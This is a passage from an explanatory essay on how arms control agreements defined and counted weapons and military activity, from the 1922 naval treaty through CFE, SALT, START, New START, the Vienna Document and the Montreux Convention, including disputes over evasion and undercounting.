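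The Americans had a doubtful case of their own. They converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The limit for these ships was 33,000 tons, but the Americans could not make them work at less than 36,000. The treaty let countries add up to 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against air and submarine attack. The United States claimed this allowance for the conversions and listed the ships at 33,000 tons with a note. The allowance was arguably meant for the later rebuilding of finished ships. But other countries could read and dispute the American interpretation, whereas Italy had given a false number.

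Countries could also disagree in good faith about what the treaty allowed. It forbade changes to the "general type of mounting" of a battleship's main guns. As gunnery improved, navies wanted to raise the guns more steeply so they would fire further. The United States at first thought the treaty prohibited this, but eventually adopted Britain's view that it did not.

### Which weapons are offensive?

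The naval limits applied to all large warships, whatever their intended use. At the League of Nations' disarmament conference in 1932, many delegations wanted instead to ban the weapons that an attacker needs and keep the ones that a defender needs. They hoped this would make every country safer without anyone having to agree on ratios.

The League of Nations' *Co-ordinating Table of the Draft Convention and of the Propositions* (1932), drawn up in March, lists the proposals. Italy wanted the conference to begin by considering a ban on war material "of a specifically aggressive character". France would have banned certain weapons unless their owners agreed to put them at the League's disposal. Germany, Austria and Hungary wanted the disarmament terms imposed on them after they lost the war to be the model for everyone. Germany also proposed abolishing air forces, which the peace treaty already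 barred it from having.

In April the conference accepted the principle and asked its land, naval and air commissions to say which weapons met any of three descriptions: the most specifically offensive, the most effective against national defence, and the most threatening to civilians. These descriptions fit different weapons. A heavy gun that can break a frontier fortress is effective against national defence but may not especially threaten a distant city, while a bomber may threaten the city but not be effective against national defence.

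The naval experts divided largely according to their countries' fleets. British and American delegates argued that the battleship was a defensive weapon and wanted to abolish the submarine. Countries with weaker navies replied that submarines protected their coasts and battleships threatened them. The land experts could not agree on how heavy a tank or how large a gun had to be to count as offensive. Germany regarded the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles had taken away from it as the offensive ones.

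Self-interest explains much of this, but the distinction was also unsound. Most weapons are useful to both attackers and defenders. An army that has been invaded needs tanks to counter-attack and heavy guns to break up the enemy's advance, and strong fortifications can free troops for an offensive elsewhere. The U.S. Naval Institute article had run into the same problem a year earlier, when it called 8-inch cruisers "essentially defensive" because they used up tonnage that could otherwise have gone to ships better suited to attacking merchant shipping. By that reasoning, the ship with bigger guns was the more defensive one. But the article also described these cruisers as a serious threat to aircraft carriers, which suggests that whether a weapon was offensive depended on how its commander used it.

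The commissions reported their disagreements, and the conference went back to measurements. Britain's draft convention of 1933 would have limited tanks to 16 tons and most new mobile land guns to a calibre of 105 mm. Like the naval figures, these were arbitrary, but an inspector could have checked them with a weighbridge and a ruler. The conference collapsed before adopting the limits.

### Counting tanks

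Sixteen NATO countries and the six members of the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in Paris in November 1990. Its aim, much like that of the 1932 proposals, was to remove the ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive. The negotiators picked five kinds of equipment that such an attack would need and set the same limit on each for both alliances in the area between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains.

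| Category | Main features | Ceiling for each alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | See below | 20,000 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | Armoured troop carriers, and lighter armoured vehicles with heavy guns | 30,000 |
| Artillery | Guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 20,000 |
| Combat aircraft | Aircraft armed and equipped to attack targets | 6,800 |
| Attack helicopters | Helicopters with guided weapons and an aiming system | 2,000 |

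No single country could have more than about two-thirds of its alliance's total, a rule aimed at the Soviet Union. For tanks, the limit was 13,300. Nobody had to decide whether a tank was offensive, because all tanks counted and both sides had to come down to the same number. The Vienna talks had stalled over how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. Equipment was easier to count, because an inspector can walk along a line of tanks, while a count of soldiers can miss those on sick leave.

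The definition of a battle tank first described the vehicle's function. A tank was a well-protected armoured vehicle with good cross-country mobility, whose main weapon was a high-velocity gun for direct fire, meaning that the crew aims at a target it can see. The definition then required the vehicle to run on tracks, weigh at least 16.5 tonnes unladen, and have a gun of at least 75 mm calibre that could rotate 360 degrees. Wheeled vehicles that entered service later would also count as tanks if they met the other criteria.

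The definition needed both the measurements and the description of a tank's role. Many self-propelled howitzers weigh more than 16.5 tonnes and have large guns in rotating turrets, so the measurements alone would have made them tanks. But their main job is to fire over long distances at targets the crew cannot see, so the treaty counted them as artillery.

A designer could get below the tank threshold by making the vehicle lighter or fixing the gun in the hull. But any such armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least six tonnes and had a direct-fire gun of at least 75 mm fell into a subcategory of armoured combat vehicles, which had its own limit of 1,500 for each alliance. The Soviet PT-76, an amphibious light tank of about 14 tonnes, was too light to count as a battle tank and fell into this group. By contrast, a carrier under 10,000 tons in 1922 escaped the carrier quota and faced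 no other quota. The 1990 treaty set a second, tighter limit for vehicles below the tank threshold, so designers had little to gain by staying just under it.

Troop carriers were harder to define because armies use the same hull for many jobs. A vehicle that looks like a troop carrier may be a mobile command post full of radios. The treaty classed such a vehicle as a "look-alike" if it shared the chassis and outward appearance of a troop carrier, had no gun of 20 mm or more, and was built or altered so that it could not carry an infantry squad. Look-alikes did not count against the ceiling, but governments had to report how many they had and where, and inspectors could look inside. The treaty also listed existing models by name, which prevented many disputes.

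### Tanks that joined the navy

The worst early dispute was about who owned the equipment. The negotiating mandate had excluded naval forces. Around the time of signature, the Soviet Union moved several army divisions to the navy as coastal defence troops. It then claimed that their equipment, and that of its naval infantry (marines), was exempt. This covered 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Interwar negotiators had worried about a similar tactic, in which governments would hide soldiers in the police.

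The other signatories replied that the treaty covered all tanks in the area except those on a short list, such as museum pieces and equipment awaiting export, and that the navy was not on the list. The text supported their reading, because the definition of a tank describes the vehicle and does not mention the service that operates it. The United States delayed ratification until the dispute was settled. In June 1991 the Soviet government promised to cut its other forces by the same number of weapons in each category, which produced the totals required by the Western reading.

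In a larger but lawful evasion, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, before signing. Under Western pressure, it made a separate political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 of them.

The treaty came into force in 1992, and by the end of 1995 its members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 pieces of equipment. Its ceilings for two alliances made less sense once one had dissolved and its former members began to join the other. A revised version, signed in 1999, would have replaced the alliance ceilings with national limits. NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, and it never took effect. Russia stopped applying the original treaty in December 2007 and formally withdrew on 7 November 2023. NATO announced the same day that its members in the treaty would suspend it for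 as long as necessary. The treaty still exists, but its ceilings and inspections no longer restrain Russia or the NATO countries.

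## Why did nuclear treaties count launchers before warheads?

Nuclear treaties counted launchers first because satellites could photograph them. The 1990 treaty on tanks let inspectors walk into a depot, but in the 1970s neither the Soviet Union nor the United States would let the other's inspectors near its missiles. Each had to check the other from outside, mainly with camera satellites, but also with radars and radio receivers that followed missile tests. The treaties use the term "national technical means" for these tools.

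A launcher is the device that holds and fires a missile, such as an underground silo, a tube in a submarine or a heavy truck. Silos take a long time to build and cannot move, and missile submarines sail from known ports. A warhead, the nuclear explosive, is small enough to hide in an ordinary building, and the missile's nose cone covers it once it is mounted. Satellites have improved much since the early treaties, but they still cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, as Pifer (2010) pointed out in *New START*.

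The first agreement, signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles at roughly what each side had or was building. The Soviet Union had about 2,350 and the United States 1,710. The Americans could accept the smaller number partly because they had more bombers, which the agreement left out, and were ahead in putting several warheads on one missile.

These warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. A reentry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. After the main engines burn out, a small steerable platform releases the reentry vehicles one at a time, each on a path to a different target. The United States replaced older missiles in its silos with 550 Minuteman III missiles carrying three warheads each. The launcher count stayed the same, but those 550 launchers carried 1,650 warheads.

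MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo, one missile with ten warheads can destroy five missiles in their silos. With one warhead on each missile, the attacker would use up two missiles for every one it destroyed. Launcher counts had been a fair proxy for destructive power when each missile had one warhead, but by the mid-1970s they were a poor one.

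### Counting by type

In June 1979, Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the second agreement, the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II). It still counted launchers but set lower ceilings for the more dangerous kinds.

| What counted | Ceiling for each side |
|---|---|
| All launchers of long-range missiles, and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
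| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs, and bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
| Launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 |
| Land-based launchers of missiles with MIRVs | 820 |

Each ceiling applied within the one above it. To enforce the lower three, each side had to know which of the other's missiles had MIRVs, and a satellite photograph of a closed silo could not show that. The negotiators solved this with a counting rule, an agreement on how much an object counts against a ceiling, regardless of what it actually carries. If a country had ever flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. Flight tests were much easier to observe than the contents of a silo, because radars could follow the separate reentry vehicles.

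The Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 had all been flight-tested both with one warhead and with several. Under the rule, every missile of these types counted as MIRVed, even if it carried only one warhead. The same principle applied to launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Soviet Ukraine, silos for single-warhead missiles looked much like nearby silos for SS-19s, and the Soviet Union agreed to count every launcher in both areas as MIRVed. Any launchers built later had to look different from the outside depending on which kind of missile they held.

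Aircraft needed a similar rule. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev bombers as tankers to refuel other aircraft. To keep them out of the count, it promised to give them "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features showing that the aircraft could not do a bomber's job, so a cosmetic change such as new paint would not have been enough.

The type rule still did not limit the number of warheads on a MIRVed missile. With ten warheads each, 820 launchers could carry 8,200. SALT II therefore limited each existing type of land-based missile to the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979, which was ten for the SS-18. It limited submarine missiles to fourteen, the number tested on the American Poseidon. The Minuteman III had flown with seven, but the United States had deployed it with no more than three and promised not to exceed that.

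A country could have got around the freeze by testing a missile with, say, ten warheads but having it make the movements for releasing fourteen, which would teach its designers how to deploy the larger number. The treaty therefore counted each release manoeuvre, whether or not the missile released anything. For each MIRVed land-based missile type, it also barred reentry vehicles lighter than those already tested on that type, which made it harder to fit more of them into the same space.

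The negotiators also worried about what a missile could carry in future. Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and its decoys and other aids for getting past defences. A missile with a large throw-weight and few warheads could carry more. SALT II banned land-based missiles with a greater throw-weight than the SS-18, the largest in service, and any additional fixed launchers for land-based missiles of any size.

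Silo size served as a further check, because a bigger missile needs a bigger silo. The 1972 agreement had allowed a silo's dimensions to grow by up to 15%, but left unclear whether the diameter and the depth could both grow. Widening a silo by 15% adds 32% to its volume, since 1.15² is about 1.32. Making it 15% deeper as well brings the increase to 52%. SALT II capped the increase at 32% of the original volume, whether the silo was made wider, deeper or both.

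### When is a missile new?

Each side could test and deploy only one new type of land-based missile, and it had to be a light one. Engineers constantly modify missiles, so the treaty needed a way to tell a modified missile from a new one. A missile counted as new if it had a different number of stages or burned a different type of fuel (solid or liquid) in any stage. It also counted as new if its length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5% from those of existing types. A country could fly an existing missile with fewer warheads or decoys, and less fuel to match, without it counting as new, even if this reduced its weight by more than 5%.

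The one permitted new missile could change somewhat during development. After its 25th launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came first, its main measurements had to stay within 5% of their values at that launch.

The 5% rule led to a long dispute in the 1980s. The Soviet Union declared a ten-warhead missile, the SS-24, as its one new type, but it was also testing the SS-25, a single-warhead missile on a road-mobile launcher. It called the SS-25 a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, which dated from the 1960s. The Reagan administration replied that the SS-25's throw-weight exceeded the older missile's by more than 5%. The two governments disagreed about the SS-13's throw-weight, and the treaty text did not give a figure, so they had no agreed baseline from which to measure the 5%.

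In February 1985 the U.S. administration also told Congress that the SS-25 broke a second SALT II rule, even if the Soviet Union was right that the missile was not a new type. For an existing type with one warhead and an aiming device, the treaty required the reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the throw-weight. This stopped a country from building a missile with one small warhead and a lot of spare capacity, then adding warheads later. By 1985 SALT II had no legal force, because the Senate had never approved it. Both governments had only said they would observe it, and the United States stopped doing so in 1986.

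### Attributed warheads and accountable throw-weight

The first START treaty, signed in July 1991, limited warheads as well as launchers. Each side could have up to 1,600 missile launchers and bombers, with up to 6,000 warheads. No more than 4,900 of the warheads could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles. The treaty attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Every American Trident D-5, for example, counted as eight warheads, however many it carried. Inspectors could now check on site that a missile carried no more than its attributed number.

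Because each type of missile was attributed a fixed number of warheads, a rival that knew the number of launchers of each type could calculate the total and use inspections to catch hidden extra warheads. But a missile attributed with four warheads might be powerful enough to carry eight, so START I also capped the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles at 3,600 tonnes. This required the parties to agree on a throw-weight for every type.

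The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-Weight* sets out how throw-weight was counted. The accountable throw-weight of an existing missile type was the greatest it had shown in any flight test. A country could keep this figure low for a new missile by testing it with a light load. The figure for a new type therefore could not be lower than the maximum load it was calculated to be able to carry 11,000 km from land or 9,500 km from a submarine. The country did this calculation itself, assuming, among other things, full fuel tanks and a perfectly round Earth that did not rotate.

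The first seven flight tests of a new type of missile normally did not count toward its throw-weight. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol*, which reproduces the American government's explanation, attributes this exclusion to a Soviet concern that, because designs change during early testing, a missile could be counted at a throw-weight that the deployed version might be unable to lift. Soviet engineers also put extra measuring equipment on early test missiles and flew them over shorter distances, which made the loads look heavier.

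Excluding all of the first seven flights would have let a country test a very heavy load without it counting. An early test therefore counted if its throw-weight exceeded the highest later result by more than 20% or 250 kg, whichever was less. Suppose the highest result after the seventh flight is 1,000 kg. An early flight with 1,150 kg is ignored, but one with 1,250 kg sets the missile's throw-weight figure. For a large missile with a highest later result of 4,000 kg, the margin is 250 kg, or about 6%.

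A country could also have exploited the choice of when to measure a missile's load. If only the load left after the engines stopped had counted, a country could have dropped a heavy dummy load just before then and learned how the missile performed with the extra weight without declaring it. The treaty instead counted what the final stage released once the missile was within 1,000 metres per second of its final speed. Anything released earlier would not have gone far enough to make a useful test.

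The rules left room for dispute over which formula applied to a missile. Negotiators wrote one formula for missiles whose final stage releases the warheads, which the Americans understood to cover only the Soviet SS-N-23. Late in the talks, the Soviet Union announced that none of its missiles, including the SS-N-23, had that design. The United States allowed the SS-N-23 to be counted under the other formula but reserved the right to challenge later missiles like it.

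START I also loosened the test for a new type of missile. A country could not raise the number of warheads attributed to an existing type, but a new type received its own number. A modified missile could qualify as new if, for example, its throw-weight rose by at least 21% and the length of its first stage changed by at least 5%. Unlike SALT II, START I listed a starting throw-weight for each existing type. It also banned encrypting the radio data from most missile tests, so the other side could check the figures. AI laws face a similar problem in deciding when a modified model counts as new.

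### Counting the warheads themselves

Attribution became less accurate as the two countries removed warheads from their missiles. In July 2009, START I attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which, according to Pifer, deployed about 2,200. It attributed almost 3,900 to Russia, which deployed an estimated 2,600 to 2,700. The launcher count had become inaccurate too. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers* (2010), by the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, gives the example of 96 tubes on four Trident submarines. These tubes still counted as deployed launchers even though the navy had converted the submarines so that the tubes could no longer hold ballistic missiles.

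New START, signed in 2010, counted the reentry vehicles on each deployed missile, so one Trident missile could now count as four warheads and another of the same type as six. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make ten inspections a year to count the warheads on deployed missiles. Every missile had its own identifying number, and each side had to notify the other whenever it moved a missile into or out of a launcher.

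Counting the warheads actually on each missile made some older rules unnecessary. START I's definition of a new type of missile had helped prevent a country from putting several warheads on a missile that counted as having one. Under New START, such a missile counted as having several, so the treaty dropped the definition. New START also treated every warhead on a long-range ballistic missile as nuclear, so inspectors did not have to tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one.

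The real load is a better measure of what a country could fire today than the attributed load, which better indicates what it could fire after a few months of preparation. Pifer estimated that the United States could raise its deployed warheads from 1,550 to perhaps more than 3,000 within months by putting stored ones back on its missiles. He saw this as insurance against Russian cheating. To Russia, it was also a way for the United States to break out of the treaty quickly. The ceiling of 800 launchers limited this danger but did not remove it.

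### Why a bomber counted as one

New START used attribution for bombers, and the number it attributed was one. Hans Kristensen, of the Federation of American Scientists, applied the rule to the forces of March 2010:

| | Estimated deployed warheads | Count under New START | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

The rule counted each bomber as one weapon and did not change the count of missile warheads, so all the uncounted weapons were for bombers. Their number is the number of weapons available for the bombers minus the number of bombers. The 36 bombers at Russia's Engels base counted as 36 weapons, but Russian bombers could carry up to 16 each, so a full load for that base would have been 576. Russia and the United States together had 1,310 uncounted weapons. Kristensen noted that this was more than all the warheads of Britain,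 China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan combined.

In peacetime, neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. The weapons were in bunkers, often at the same base. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010), the United States wanted to count and verify the weapons at bomber bases, but Russia refused. Keeping inspectors out of weapon stores was therefore one of the concessions needed to reach the treaty. Whether the rule of one weapon per bomber counted too few weapons or too many depends on what "deployed" means. If it means loaded on an aircraft, the rule counted too many.

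Bombers are also less suited to a surprise attack. They take hours to arrive, their commanders can call them back, and they have to get past air defences. American negotiators had sought favourable treatment for bombers for about 40 years. Under SALT II, a bomber with twenty long-range cruise missiles counted once toward the ceiling of 1,320, the same as a missile launcher. START I counted a bomber with such missiles as carrying fewer than it could, and any other bomber as carrying one weapon.

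Kristensen accepted that verification was difficult but asked why each bomber had to count as only one warhead. He suggested ten, or twelve, which he described as a medium load. A higher number would not have required inspecting the bunkers, so Russia's refusal to allow inspections there does not explain the choice of one. Bombers are slower than missiles, which justifies some discount, but not necessarily one of more than 90%.

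The rule also left more room for missiles, which are faster than bombers. A country with 60 bombers could have 1,490 warheads on missiles and stay within the limit of 1,550. With 16 weapons for each bomber, it would have 2,450 available, more than the 2,200 allowed by the 2002 Moscow Treaty. Under that treaty, the United States counted weapons stored at bomber bases, so it moved many of them to central storage to reduce its total. New START removed that incentive. Kristensen still wanted both countries to ratify it, mainly for its inspections.

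### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits American or Russian strategic weapons. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main numerical limits for another year. The offer did not include verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Donald Trump called it a good idea, but his government gave no formal answer before the treaty lapsed. A week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026).

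Without inspections, neither side can confirm the other's warhead count, although satellites can still find the launchers. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators in 2010, warned the Senate in February that Russia could pull ahead in loading extra warheads if both sides abandoned the limits. In 2010, however, Kristensen thought Russia's missiles were already carrying nearly as many warheads as they could hold and that the United States had the advantage.

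*What comes after New START?*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, says the American government wants a successor treaty that includes China and limits all Russian warheads, including those New START left out. The main omission was Russia's large stock of shorter-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons. Many of these can use launchers that also fire conventional weapons, so counting launchers would reveal little about them. Inspectors would have to count warheads in storage, and Russia refused that kind of access for its bomber weapons.

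A 2021 report by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace proposed starting with inspections of empty warhead storage sites. Inspectors would visit a few sites that both governments had agreed on, open the containers and confirm that they held no warheads. Both sides would learn how to inspect such places, though the visits would not limit any weapons. The report recommended that the next treaty cover only strategic offensive weapons, because a broader negotiation might collapse. For cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, it proposed a confidential exchange of numbers, on the grounds that limits on most of them would be unworkable.

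A shared ceiling of 1,550 warheads would not restrain China. NTI, which researches nuclear and other mass-casualty threats, cites an American estimate that China has a little over 600 warheads and is heading for 1,000 by 2030. A much lower shared ceiling would require deep American and Russian cuts, and separate ceilings would give China a smaller allowance by treaty, as Japan had under the naval treaty of 1922. In February China refused to join disarmament talks and repeated that the United States and Russia should cut first.

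In October, Russia's presidential spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that future talks could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. The arms control researcher Nikolai Sokov, quoted in SAN's *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*, expects that a successor treaty will probably have to address missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as well as total stockpiles. These are hard to count in a single unit, because a missile interceptor has no obvious equivalent in warheads.

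Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. That morning Trump said the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat the usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks. The agreed text, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons and proposes no limit on launchers, warheads or anything else.

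## How can the length and scale of military activity be limited?

A treaty that caps tanks or launchers doesn't stop a country from moving them to a border and practising an invasion. An army on exercise has already left its barracks with fuel and weapons, so a neighbour may not be able to tell a rehearsal from an attack until the attack begins. Some agreements therefore limit what forces do, how many take part and how long they stay.

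The main rules on military exercises in Europe are in the *Vienna Document 2011* of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Russia and the United States. The document is a political commitment, not a treaty, and covers Russia only as far east as the Urals. The table takes its lower levels from Shakirov's *The Future of the Vienna Document* (2019) and its highest from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

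| Forces in one exercise | Notify others 42 days ahead | Invite observers | At most one above this level in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 | 40,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 | 900 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Artillery pieces | 250 | 250 | 900 |

A column applies to any exercise that reaches at least one of its figures. The first two columns are triggers, while the last limits how often a state may hold very large exercises. Each state must also accept at least three inspections a year.

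The notification thresholds fell as relations improved. The *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, set the threshold at 25,000 troops. The 1986 Stockholm agreement lowered it to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, which later became the threshold for inviting observers.

### Exercises without warning

Armies sometimes test their readiness by calling out troops without warning. Announcing such an exercise to 56 other states six weeks ahead would spoil the surprise, so the Vienna Document lets a government notify them when the troops start moving. The government also doesn't have to invite observers if the exercise lasts less than 72 hours. But a government planning an attack would also want to give no warning.

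In late February 2014 Vladimir Putin ordered a no-notice inspection of forces in western and central Russia, and his defence minister said it covered 150,000 soldiers. According to ECFR's *Rehearsals for war*, a deputy minister, Anatoly Antonov, said that for the purposes of the Vienna Document the exercise involved no more than 38,000 people for 72 hours. Those figures put it within the time limit for exercises without observers and just below the 40,000-troop level. Russian forces began seizing Crimea that week, and NATO (2017) accuses Russia of using the inspection to hide their movements.

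Another no-notice exercise began in March 2015 with Russia's Northern Fleet and spread across the country. According to the European Leadership Network, it ran from 16 to 21 March and grew to 80,000 personnel. It was too long for the 72-hour exemption, so whether Russia had to invite observers depended on how many of the 80,000 were land forces taking part in one exercise within the area covered. Norway, which borders the Northern Fleet's home region, concluded that Russia had not broken the rules. NATO StratCom COE's *Russian snap exercises in the High North* contrasts Norway's conclusion with NATO's view that the growing number of such exercises violated the spirit of the document.

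### When is it one exercise?

The observer rule applies to land forces in "the same exercise activity conducted under a single operational command". A government can stay below 13,000 troops by treating a large exercise as several smaller ones, each with its own commander. It can also leave sailors, air crews and troops east of the Urals out of its count, because the rule does not cover them.

Every year Russia holds a large exercise in a different part of the country. The one in the west is called Zapad, the Russian word for "west", and Belarus takes part. NATO published the numbers that Russia announced beside estimates of how many really took part:

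| Exercise | Region | Announced by Russia | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | South | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Tsentr 2011 | Centre | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | West | 11,920 | 90,000 |
| Vostok 2014 | East | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Centre | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | South | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | West | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

NATO points out that Russia announced very large exercises only in its central and eastern districts, which Russia treats as outside the Vienna Document's area. In the west and south, the announced totals were repeatedly just under 13,000 troops. A Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, said the figures for the 2008 exercise were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting foreign observers.

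The pattern is hard to explain as chance, but the estimates are rougher than the table suggests. NATO does not say how it made them. Its estimate for Vostok 2014 is about 50% higher than the announced figure, even though Russia did not need to understate the size of that exercise to avoid observers, so the two sides were probably counting different people.

RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017), by the military analyst Igor Sutyagin, shows how an outsider can check a declared number. Russia and Belarus said 10,200 troops would exercise in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. They also had to report tanks, armoured vehicles and guns. Sutyagin looked for units with that equipment and found the Russian part matched two regiments and a reconnaissance battalion, with about 4,700 men in total. This raised the overall total to 14,900. He then added a tank division of 9,600, because the Russian defence ministry had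 ordered 4,162 railway carriages for transport to Belarus. He also added about 41,000 troops from other formations that he believed were taking part unannounced. His final estimate was 65,000 to 70,000 troops.

Sutyagin published this before the exercise started, and part of it seems to have been wrong. His figures imply more than 20,000 troops in Belarus, but NATO later put the number there at about 12,000. The lower total of 14,900 does not rely on the railway carriages, but it assumes that the regiments came at full strength. Other governments' estimates ranged from Poland's 100,000 to Ukraine's 240,000.

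In 2021 Russia itself announced a total far above the limit, telling the other OSCE states that up to 200,000 people would take part in Zapad-2021 but that only 6,400 of them, on Russian territory, counted under the Vienna Document (Gavrilov, *On the “Zapad-2021” joint strategic exercise*, 2021). In its *AOB Statement on Russian ZAPAD-21* (2021), the United States Mission to the OSCE asked what Russia meant by a "single operational command", and why it had not announced the exercise by November 2019, as the rule for more than 40,000 troops required.

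After the exercise, Russia defended its troop count in *On the outcome of the “Zapad-2021” exercise in September 2021* (Delegation of the Russian Federation, 2021). It said it had sent its notification 42 days ahead and did not have to invite observers, because no more than 9,000 Russian and foreign troops had taken part in the Russian phase. It said it had still let military attachés from 34 countries watch one day at the Mulino training ground, but had not invited NATO countries because they had not invited Russian attachés to their own exercise, Defender Europe 2021.

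Some of the gap between 200,000 and 6,400 is legitimate, because the exercise included ships, aircraft and headquarters. The equipment figures also suggest that most of the 200,000 were not manoeuvring with armoured units. Russia reported 290 tanks, or one for every 690 people, compared with one for every 51 in 2017. But *Zapad 2017 vs Zapad 2021*, from the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, cites Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff, as saying that 20,000 troops exercised at Mulino alone on 13 September. Mulino is far from the sea, so few of them can have been sailors. If Gerasimov was right, the delegation's figure of 9,000 is hard to believe.

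Shakirov, a Russian analyst, considers both the no-notice exercises and those with just under 13,000 troops formally lawful. He reports that Russia refused to tighten the document separately because it wanted NATO to end its policy of deterrence and discuss conventional forces as a whole. He still recommended that Russia hold one large exercise with full observation as a gesture. Lowering the threshold would have helped only a little, because a government that decides for itself what counts as one exercise can split a large one into smaller ones. A rule that added up all the troops exercising in a region in the same week would be harder to avoid.

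In early 2022, Russia and Belarus said a joint exercise was too small to require notification. The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports nearly 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus and says the exercise masked preparations for the invasion of Ukraine.

Russia probably exaggerated the size of the next Zapad, in 2025. Putin said 100,000 troops took part, but Lithuania's State Security Department counted at most 30,000 people in the whole exercise and thought he had inflated his figure to deter opponents. Belarus had first announced more than 13,000 troops, enough to require observers, and then cut the exercise back, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise*. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) reported that American officers watched the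 Belarusian stage, which Minsk said had 7,000 troops.

### Twenty-one days in the Black Sea

The Montreux Convention of 1936 limits the presence of foreign navies and is much easier to check. Every warship entering the Black Sea from the Mediterranean has to pass through the Turkish Straits, which are only about 700 metres wide at one point in Istanbul. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives these limits for countries without a Black Sea coast:

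- Together they may have 45,000 tons of warships in the Black Sea, and no single country may have more than 30,000.
- Each ship must leave within 21 days.
- No more than nine foreign warships, with a total of 15,000 tons, may be passing through the Straits at one time.

Turkey knows the size of each ship and the day it entered, so it needs only a list and a calendar to check compliance. The unit is also defined as a long ton of 1,016 kilograms, according to SLDinfo's *The Montreux Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (2014). On a total of 45,000 tons, using metric tonnes instead would make a difference of 720 tonnes, about the size of a small warship.

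The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Convention Relating to the Regime of the Straits*, an earlier agreement concluded at Lausanne in 1923, used a less convenient measure. It let each outside power send a force as large as the strongest fleet of any Black Sea country, so an international commission had to keep finding out how large that fleet was. Several powers could also each send a force of that size, and together they would have outnumbered any local navy. The 1936 convention limited the combined tonnage of all outsiders, initially to 30,000 tons, which could rise to 45,000 if the strongest local fleet grew.

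Despite the 21-day rule, an outside navy can lawfully keep a ship in the Black Sea all year. The convention sets no minimum period away, so a country could send about 17 ships in succession, though this costs money and lets Turkey see every arrival. A ship that overstays is easy to spot. In 2014 the American frigate *Taylor* damaged its propeller and overstayed by 11 days, and Russia publicly complained.

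Definitions caused more trouble than dates. The Montreux Convention lets Black Sea countries send larger warships through the Straits, but not aircraft carriers. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union called its carriers "aircraft-carrying cruisers", as World Politics Review's *Under Montreux Convention, Turkey Controls Black Sea Access in Wartime* recounts. The ships also carried heavy missiles, which made the name somewhat more plausible, and Turkey let them pass.

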